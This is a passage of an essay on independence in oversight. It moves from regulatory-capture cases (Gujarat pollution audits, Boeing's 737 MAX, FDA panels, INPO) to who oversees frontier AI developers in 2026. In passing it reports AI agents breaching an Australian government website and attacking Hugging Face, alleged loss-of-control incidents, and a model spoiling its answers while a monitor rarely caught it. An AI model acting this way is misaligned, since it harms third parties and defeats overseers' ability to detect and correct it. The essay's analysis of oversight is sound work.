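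One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start up since 1938. But in 1978 Congress opened the market to new airlines, although most of the existing ones had opposed it. An admiring essay in ProMarket about Stigler's article still says he "overclaims". This seems right, because his theory explains why an industry often wins but not why it sometimes loses.

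### A shared outlook

In Stigler's account, officials and politicians pursue their own interests. Kwak (2014) argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that regulators can also adopt the industry's view of the world and sincerely believe that what the industry wants is good for the public. He calls this cultural capture.

Kwak, an American law professor, argues that regulators are more likely to accept a view from people they regard as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so many regulators dealt with lobbyists who had done the same jobs. Kwak also tells of a bank executive who introduced himself to a visitor he took for a member of the new consumer protection bureau. "No, I'm one of you," replied the visitor, who worked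 for the agency that regulated the bank.

Before the financial crisis that began in 2007, the agencies that supervised American banks mostly gave them the looser rules they wanted. One agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, depended on fees from the banks it supervised and seems to have courted them with a promise of light regulation. It even let one bank, IndyMac, backdate new capital, which made the bank look stronger than it was.

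That case fits an ordinary financial motive, but cultural capture is much harder to demonstrate. Kwak cites experiments in which people favoured members of their own group for no good reason. Swiss officer trainees, for example, trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted other trainees, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. But trusting a platoon-mate is very different from setting capital rules for a bank. Regulators also had plausible arguments that deregulation would make credit cheaper, and Kwak admits that it will usually be impossible to prove what decided a policy.

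A shared outlook doesn't always favour the industry. People who join the US Environmental Protection Agency often want to protect the environment, and some critics say that environmental groups have captured the agency.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that financial dependence distorts oversight comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. From 1996, its most polluting plants had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the report to the plant and to the state's pollution control board.

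The rules required auditors to have relevant degrees and get a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The board could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. At these prices, many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

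Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's cooperation. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a two-year reform.

The researchers assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random, and the plant had to accept him. They paid every auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

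The other plants kept the old system, but near the end of the second year the colleges secretly re-checked some of them too. Auditors had reported that 73% of these plants emitted particulates, a common air pollutant, at levels just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it). The re-checks found only 19% in that range. Auditors had reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit, but the re-checks found that 59% did.

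At plants under the old system, the re-checks found 56% of readings within the limits across all pollutants, but auditors reported about 85%. The reform cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about five. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations where the plant hadn't hired them, so the reform evidently didn't work just by attracting more honest auditors.

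About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both sets of plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

This result is less secure than the one about false reports. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants polluting less.

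The experiment also can't show which part of the reform caused its effects. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but each part probably depended on the others. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency. Without re-checks, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and invented readings as before. Duflo and colleagues also warn that over a longer period the colleges might start to collude with the auditors.

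Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could choose who audited a plant. Plants there pay a fixed price, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the four economists' research network. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules don't mention conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid.

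Engineers can check an auditor's pollution reading by repeating it. Much other oversight involves judgements about designs or risks, which are harder to check, and an auditor making them can be lenient without recording a false number.

### Boeing's own inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. Under an older system, the FAA appointed these employees itself. In 2009 it gave Boeing broader authority, letting the company choose them and have them report to its managers.

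The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The first crash killed 189 people and the second killed 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). On both flights, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

In its preliminary findings, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) identified "inherent conflicts of interest" among the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work. Its *Final Committee Report*, published that September, describes a 2012 simulator test. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing employees with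 FAA authority knew about the test but didn't report it to the agency.

The committee also publicised a survey Boeing had carried out in 2016. Of the authorised employees who answered, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX, so the company had a financial reason to play down anything new that pilots would have to learn.

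The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, but American and foreign aviation authorities had reached similar conclusions in a 2019 technical review. They found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently, and they saw signs of undue pressure on Boeing's authorised employees.

Delegating work to Boeing doesn't explain everything that went wrong. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS while the agency's own staff were deciding how much training pilots needed. A jury later acquitted one of the two. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that FAA managers also sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with Boeing. Those managers worked for the government, so a ban on company inspectors wouldn't have stopped them.

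Delegated certification has also produced many safe aircraft over a long period. No passenger died in an accident on an American airline between February 2009 and April 2018, although pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit. In December 2020, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer chose for certification work and banned managers from interfering with that work.

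### Votes on new drugs

Financial ties can matter even when a government agency appoints the experts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside specialists whether a drug is safe and effective, and it usually follows their advice. Many of these specialists have financial ties to drug companies, such as consulting fees, research grants or shares.

In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial tie only to the company that made the drug had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for the company, a member with such a tie would have had about a 60% chance.

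The odds were about five times as high for members who sat on that company's advisory board but not on any competitor's, which would raise an even chance to about 83%. This estimate is fairly imprecise. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not clearly differ from members with no ties.

One would expect this pattern if dependence matters, because an adviser with many clients relies less on each one. But the study can't prove that money changed anyone's vote. A specialist who already thinks highly of a company's drugs may be more willing to work for it, and the company may be more likely to invite her.

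Individual bias may also have little effect on a committee's decision. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Peter Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found only a weak relationship between some kinds of financial tie and members' votes. Excluding everyone with a conflict wouldn't have changed the outcome of any meeting where the researchers could test this. A ban on all ties would therefore have removed some of the FDA's most experienced advisers without changing those outcomes. A narrower ban on people who work only for the company under review looks easier to defend.

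### Industry oversight that worked

An overseer with no ties to an industry may know little about it. Boeing's engineers understood the 737 better than anyone at the FAA. Some of what an overseer needs to know, such as which alarms the staff have learned to ignore, may not be written down. Defenders of oversight by industry often point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American power companies created in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

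The companies fund INPO and sit on its board. About every two years, it sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other plants. The team watches people work and compares what they do with the best practice elsewhere. INPO then grades the plant and keeps the grade from the public, but the heads of all the companies learn the grades at a private meeting, where a poor one is embarrassing.

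American reactors became much more reliable over the next two decades, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. Nobody can say how much INPO contributed, because the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and there was no comparison group like the one in Gujarat.

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is the best-known account of INPO. Its title refers to the companies' belief that an accident at any one plant could turn the public against all of them. Each company therefore had a selfish reason to want the others inspected strictly. Most also sold electricity in separate territories, so they had little to lose by sharing what they knew, whereas frontier AI developers compete for the same customers. INPO left lobbying to other organisations, so its inspectors didn't have to defend the industry in public.

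Poor grades also had consequences. The industry's mutual insurer took them into account, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, could close a plant. Rees thought this threat was essential. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant had not improved enough. In 1987 the commission shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board of directors that its management was failing, and the company's two top executives left.

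INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor federal inspectors had caught it.

### Five questions for any overseer

These cases suggest five questions to ask about an overseer.

1. Who appoints it? Gujarat's plants and Boeing chose the people who checked them. A government can make the choice instead, but Schumpeter warned that ministers may appoint their friends. A lottery among qualified candidates avoids both problems, provided that someone independent decides who is qualified.

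2. Who pays it, and can they stop? Drug companies' fees cover much of the cost of the FDA's reviews, but a company that dislikes a decision can't take its application to a rival agency. American banks often could change regulators, which is why the Office of Thrift Supervision had reason to court them. Industry money is less dangerous when the law sets the amount and the firm can't choose who receives it.

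3. Who controls its access? Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, even under the reform, so a plant could run its filters properly for the day. The colleges came unannounced. An overseer also needs to see results that it didn't know to ask for, like Boeing's simulator test.

4. Who may publish its findings? Researchers could look for bias on the FDA's committees because the agency had made the members' votes and financial interests public. INPO's secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether INPO is too lenient. Where publication would help attackers, an overseer could still report to a legislature or regulator without asking the company's permission.

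5. Who can act on them? INPO needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close a plant. In Gujarat, the pollution board threatened closure or cut off the power or water in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits told the board about both kinds of plant, and only the dirtiest ones cleaned up.

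## Who oversees the frontier AI developers

An honest audit is of little use unless someone can act on it. The pollution board in Gujarat could at least cut off a plant's power, but most of the people who check frontier AI developers can only report their findings to the company or, sometimes, the public. The table compares each kind of overseer on the same five questions, as of late November 2026.

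| Overseer | Who appoints it? | Who pays? | What can it see? | Who controls publication? | What can it do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety staff | The company | The company | Most internal systems | The company | Advise the leadership |
| OpenAI's board safety committee | The board | OpenAI | What staff and assessors report to it | OpenAI | Stop a release |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Trustees have no financial stake | What Anthropic reports to it | The trustees, who need not report publicly | Elect and remove some directors |
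| Third-party evaluators on OpenAI's 2025 terms | OpenAI | OpenAI offers to; some decline | Early models, sometimes their written reasoning | OpenAI approves reports | Advise |
| METR, embedded at Anthropic | Anthropic | Mainly donors | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see | METR, after narrow redactions | Advise |
| Assessors embedded at OpenAI | OpenAI | Varies; Transluce takes no fee | Selected models, records and staff | The assessor, after redactions | Advise |
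| UK AI Security Institute | British government | British taxpayers | What developers agree to show | The institute, within its agreements with developers | Advise |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | Whatever it can legally demand | The Commission, within secrecy rules | Fine a developer or order a withdrawal |
| Certifiers under California's SB 813, as introduced | The state approves them; developers choose among them | Developers | What their approved plans require | They report yearly to the state | Withdraw a certificate |
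| Auditors under the White House accord | The company | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Advise |

### Safety staff and board committees

A developer's own safety staff know its models better than any outsider does, and companies sometimes listen to them. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, though no outsider had the power to prevent the launch. This is evidence that employed experts can restrain their employer, but it doesn't show how often they succeed, because a company has little reason to announce warnings that its leaders overruled.

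More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026, so being paid by an AI company doesn't stop every employee from speaking publicly. But signing a public statement gives employees no power over their company's next model.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The change is defensible, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's stock market filing to mean that it still won't slow down unless the whole industry does. But the safety staff had been working under a rule that their employer could remove when it became expensive.

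OpenAI's agents also breached an Australian government website in June, and the company did not tell the government until September. Even if OpenAI found out late, officials did not know for months that they had anything to repair. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the disclosure as one of a wave of admissions after the July attack on Hugging Face.

Staff who want to warn outsiders take a personal risk. OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, shortly before it brought in new outside assessors. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is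 right, but the dismissals may deter other staff from speaking either way. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager with the power to deal with it. A private evaluator is neither, so the law may not protect an employee who reports a danger to one.

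The directors oversee the staff. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by a professor of machine learning, can stop a model's release. OpenAI confirmed this power in 2025 when it reached agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California about its corporate structure. Few other overseers in the table can block a release, but the committee's members are directors of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

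Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* They are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Narasimhan has relevant experience because drug companies need regulators' approval for their products. But neither man is an AI researcher, so they probably depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a test was any good.

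### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has also set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to be financially independent of the company. The Trust has five seats for trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees own no part of Anthropic and elect some of its directors.

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it explained that shareholders can normally elect, remove and sue directors, so directors have good reason to put shareholders first. People who might suffer from a company's products without ever dealing with it, such as the residents of the town by the water plant, have no such power. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to weigh the public's interests against profit. But the company recognised that this gave them no particular incentive to do so, and the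 Trust was supposed to provide one.

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search for people with "thoughtfulness, strong character, and a deep understanding" of AI's risks and benefits. These are close to the qualities Dahl said guardians would need. Trustees serve one-year terms. Existing trustees select new ones after consulting Anthropic, and the public has no vote at any stage.

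Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, says that directors elected by the Trust will hold a majority of the seats on Anthropic's board. But Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* counts only three of the seven directors as the Trust's free choice. Ordinary shareholders elect another three, and Anthropic's seven founders will have 50.1% of the votes in those elections. The Trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

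Suppose the trustees wanted to replace the chief executive over a dangerous release and the founders wanted to keep him. The Trust can't dismiss him directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so it would need four votes on the board and could count on three at most. The fourth would have to come from a director the founders' committee had approved. That director might well side with the Trust, since the founders couldn't remove a director on their own.

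A single vacancy can end the Trust's majority on Anthropic's board. Anthropic announced in 2026 that Narasimhan's appointment had given Trust-appointed directors a majority. By 7 October, one of the Trust's four seats was empty, according to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The Trust's directors then had three of the six votes, and the chief executive could break a tie.

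Shareholders can also change the Trust without its consent if a large enough majority agrees. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule it. Such a provision makes sense because the Trust is an experiment and its trustees might turn out to be foolish or corrupt. But the people who can correct the trustees own shares in the company the trustees are supposed to restrain. The agreement that sets out the details isn't public.

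The Trust does well on pay, since its trustees don't get richer when Anthropic releases a model. Its power is more limited, because choosing directors is a slow way to influence a company. OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical, and trustees facing a decision that fast could do little except contact the directors they had already chosen.

### Testing from outside

Until the autumn of 2026, most outside experts tested models under contracts like those described in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI chose the testers, gave them early versions of a model and sometimes let them read the model's written reasoning. It offered to pay all of them regardless of their results, and some declined the payment. Testers had to submit their reports to OpenAI for approval. Under the contracts, their findings about unreleased models were OpenAI's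 confidential information.

METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do without human help, is perhaps the best known of these testers. It doesn't depend on developers' fees, so it avoids the most obvious problem with the Gujarat auditors. But when METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. A lawyer can reasonably check for trade secrets, but it is harder to see why the people who manage a company's public image should have to approve a safety report.

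METR showed more independence after the Hugging Face attack. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated OpenAI's agents and published their own findings in August. They planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, the researchers received more complete records only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

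Six days was still very little time for that much material, and the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their warning that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, added that nobody had good methods for understanding what large numbers of agents do together. The researchers were honest about these limits, which mean that their report can't rule out problems they didn't find.

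OpenAI removed non-public information from the report. The researchers changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments, though they said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also said they had decided what to write and cut partly with a risk in mind, that the report might deter developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They stood by their findings, and there is no good reason to doubt them. But like the Gujarat auditors, they had a reason to want companies to invite them back.

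### Working inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let evaluators work inside the company. Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access".

Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testing the model alone would also miss dangers that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover all the places where a model is running.

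Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Anthropic gave METR fairly generous terms. It announced on 15 October that METR's work had begun (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require certain narrow redactions. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it may say so publicly without revealing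 what was removed.

The answers are weaker for newer evaluators. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while those at the next level see more and can publish without approval. METR is at the top level. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing what Anthropic has written about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. A probationary period makes sense when the information is dangerous, but it also gives a new evaluator a reason to write a first report that Anthropic will like.

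Anthropic's first announced partner was Accenture, a consulting company. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also makes money by helping other businesses use Claude, and in 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group for that purpose. This business seems hard to reconcile with AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from people who do this work, which says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine. Accenture's specialists may be honest, but a harsh report on Claude could hurt their employer's sales.

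Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel isn't perfect. The main difference is that Anthropic invited METR, whereas a bank can't ask its examiner to leave. The parallel also recalls Kwak's account of regulators who came to see the world as bankers did. METR's team will spend months among likeable colleagues who worry about the same dangers and may have gone to the same universities. METR keeps the team's work separate from the rest of its staff, which protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer outsiders able to tell the team when its judgement has drifted.

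### Working inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, each on different terms.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published the terms of its work with OpenAI in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff were to start in early December and spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI tests for deception and similar behaviour. They take no payment, although OpenAI supplies the computing power and had to approve each of them. OpenAI also decides whether they may see more than the agreed material, and Transluce says this is not "employee-like" access.

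Two of the terms partly make up for these limits. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so the public will at least learn something from a refusal. It will also give an unredacted report to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can act on it.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found something alarming in a model like GPT-6.1 Astra while OpenAI kept that model in-house, OpenAI's own committee would hear about it, which is far better than nothing, but the public would not.

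Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models secretly work against their developers. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* says that Apollo may explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but if an engineer mentioned that someone had switched off a monitor, Apollo might be able to report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

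OpenAI also approves a list of employees whom Apollo may talk to freely. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, they must bring OpenAI in before a substantive conversation. Given the recent dismissals, few employees with bad news are likely to come forward on those terms. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages either. So they might miss something like Boeing's simulator test.

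METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed, which is part of *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, differs from the others in that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to a hired service than to an outside inspection.

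OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That request is reasonable if the finding would help attackers and the delay has an end. Mowshowitz seems right that people should welcome the assessments, which no law required, while recognising that they fall well short of what Altman promised.

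### Governments

The UK's AI Security Institute is publicly funded, so no developer can dismiss it or cut its budget. Its weakness is that it relies on developers to grant it access voluntarily. A company can also still release a model after the institute publishes an alarming report on it.

The European Union's AI Office has much stronger legal powers. It is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the source code. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a month before OpenAI released Astra.

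On paper, the AI Office gives the best answers to the five questions. But the Act doesn't require the office's approval before a release, so an order to withdraw a model may come too late. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it applies less to agents running inside an American laboratory, like those that attacked Hugging Face. The office also has to be able to interpret the records it demands, because a company can comply with the law by handing over a million pages that nobody in Brussels understands.

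Some American states are trying to use private auditors. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify developers' safety practices. A certified developer would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by its models. State approval would have kept out the worst certifiers, but developers could still have picked a lenient one from the rest. The version of California's AB 1405 that the Assembly passed in 2025 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would accept complaints about them. Illinois's SB 315 also provides for outside audits.

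Developers backed the two California measures. Stigler would have expected an industry to welcome rules that let it choose its own inspectors and reduce its legal risks. Developers' support doesn't prove the rules are bad, since a careful company may also want a law that binds its careless rivals. One way to tell these motives apart would be to see which developers still supported a law that used the Gujarat approach of assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund. Such a law would remove the auditors' main reason to be lenient.

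The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is much looser. It is one page long and includes independent evaluation among its four measures, but it doesn't specify how to carry it out. It is also voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Governments can also act after the damage is done. In November California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control, and he described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 such incidents. If that number is proven in court, it will count seriously against oversight by employees, who presumably knew about many of the incidents before the public did. So far it is an allegation. A court can compel OpenAI to hand over records that no embedded assessor is allowed to see, but the process may take years.

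### Where the experts work

All of these overseers recruit from a small group of people, and most of that group works in industry. Stanford University's AI Index found that in 2011, roughly 41% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry and roughly 41% into academia. By 2022, 71% went into industry and 20% into academia. A later edition found that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024.

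A lack of equipment hinders outside oversight as much as a lack of people. In 2025 OpenAI tested how dangerous someone could make one of its openly available models by retraining it for harm. It asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiment, because few organisations other than the major laboratories had the necessary infrastructure. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to their comments. But hardly anyone outside the companies can repeat the largest AI experiments the way the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings.

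Anthropic has $131 billion in funds, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the company's filing. That is more than a thousand times the annual budget of the AI Security Institute, which was about £66 million in 2025.

People also move between the developers and the organisations that oversee them. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the organisation that METR grew out of, served as one of Anthropic's first trustees, and then left to join the American government's AI safety institute. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and Jade Leung worked there before she became chief technology officer of the British institute. Others have moved in the opposite direction. Korbak worked at the British institute before he joined OpenAI, and Balesni came from Apollo.

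These are only examples, and they don't show that anyone went easy on a former employer. Balesni and Korbak say they lost their jobs over their dealings with evaluators, which hardly suggests that they were protecting their careers. Former insiders also know where to look for problems. But staff, evaluators and officials who trained together may make the same mistakes. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which should help with divided loyalties but can't do much about mistakes that come from a shared education.

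### Delegates, guardians and advisers

Only the EU's AI Office clearly has both a delegated job and the power to do it. Elected governments and the European Parliament gave it its authority and can take it back. Certifiers of the kind SB 813 first proposed would also hold delegated power, but less of it, because a developer could do without a certificate. The AI Security Institute also answers to an elected government, which gave it a job but not the authority to refuse a release.

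Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to guardianship. Its members are selected for their knowledge and character, they choose their own successors, and the public can't remove them. They aren't full guardians, because shareholders can overrule them and a legislature could regulate the company without their consent. OpenAI's safety committee has more power over individual releases but is no more answerable to voters.

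Everyone else in the table can only give advice, including METR's team at Anthropic, despite its access. A developer can read an embedded evaluator's report and still release the model the same day. The advice may still influence the developer if the evaluators can publish it, since a company that has ignored a public warning will find it hard to claim in court that it didn't know about the risk. But the warning would have to come out before the model does, and none of the published terms guarantees that.

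## Ways to divide the decision between experts and citizens

Several theorists have proposed dividing the decision so that experts supply the evidence and ordinary people judge what to do about it, because experts are better at measuring a model than at saying how much danger people should accept. The proposals differ in where they separate the two roles and in who makes the final decision.

### Citizens choose the ends

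Thomas Christiano, an American political philosopher, proposes that citizens choose the aims their society should pursue and that legislators, with the help of experts, work out how to achieve them. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Values Only Voting* (2017), a critique of the idea, explains that Christiano thinks ordinary people can deliberate competently about aims but would have to master economics, sociology and political science to choose the means. His proposal resembles the usual reply to Plato's comparison of the state to a ship, that the passengers pick the harbour and the navigator steers.

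Citizens who can't follow the experts' reasoning need some other assurance that the experts are pursuing the right aims. Christiano relies partly on people with overlapping knowledge to provide it. A hospital's network engineer can follow much of what a security researcher says, the hospital's manager can follow the engineer, and a patients' group can question the manager. He also expects experts to rule out policies based on theories that no serious specialist accepts and leave the choice among the rest to politics.

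In the Astra case, citizens might have said that protecting hospitals mattered more than giving subscribers early access. But Astra could help a hospital's attackers as well as its defenders, so protecting hospitals is a reason both to release the model and to hold it back. Citizens would also have to say how much risk they would accept.

Citizens would also depend on whoever worded the question. In the flu problem, the wording changed most people's choice. Ivanković argues in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* that Christiano's account of experts should include people who know how to influence choices.

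### Rival experts before a jury

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk wants citizens to consider facts and values together. In her book *Politics and Expertise*, she proposes a "science court" to debate a choice between two clear options, such as a strict or a looser Covid lockdown. She explains in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022) that scientists on each side would defend their view and question their opponents, which should expose the uncertainty in the evidence. A randomly selected jury would then choose between the options.

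The idea goes back to the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who campaigned for such a court in the 1960s and 1970s, according to LSE's *Book Review* (2022). In his version, scientists would have served as judges and settled only the factual disputes. Pamuk writes in Page 99 Test (2022) that she rejects both features as too technocratic.

A court like this has an advantage over a panel whose organisers write the briefing. If OpenAI's side left out how rarely a monitor had caught Astra spoiling its answers, the other side would have good reason to bring it up. The Cambridge board on gene splicing, which heard scientists on both sides, worked similarly.

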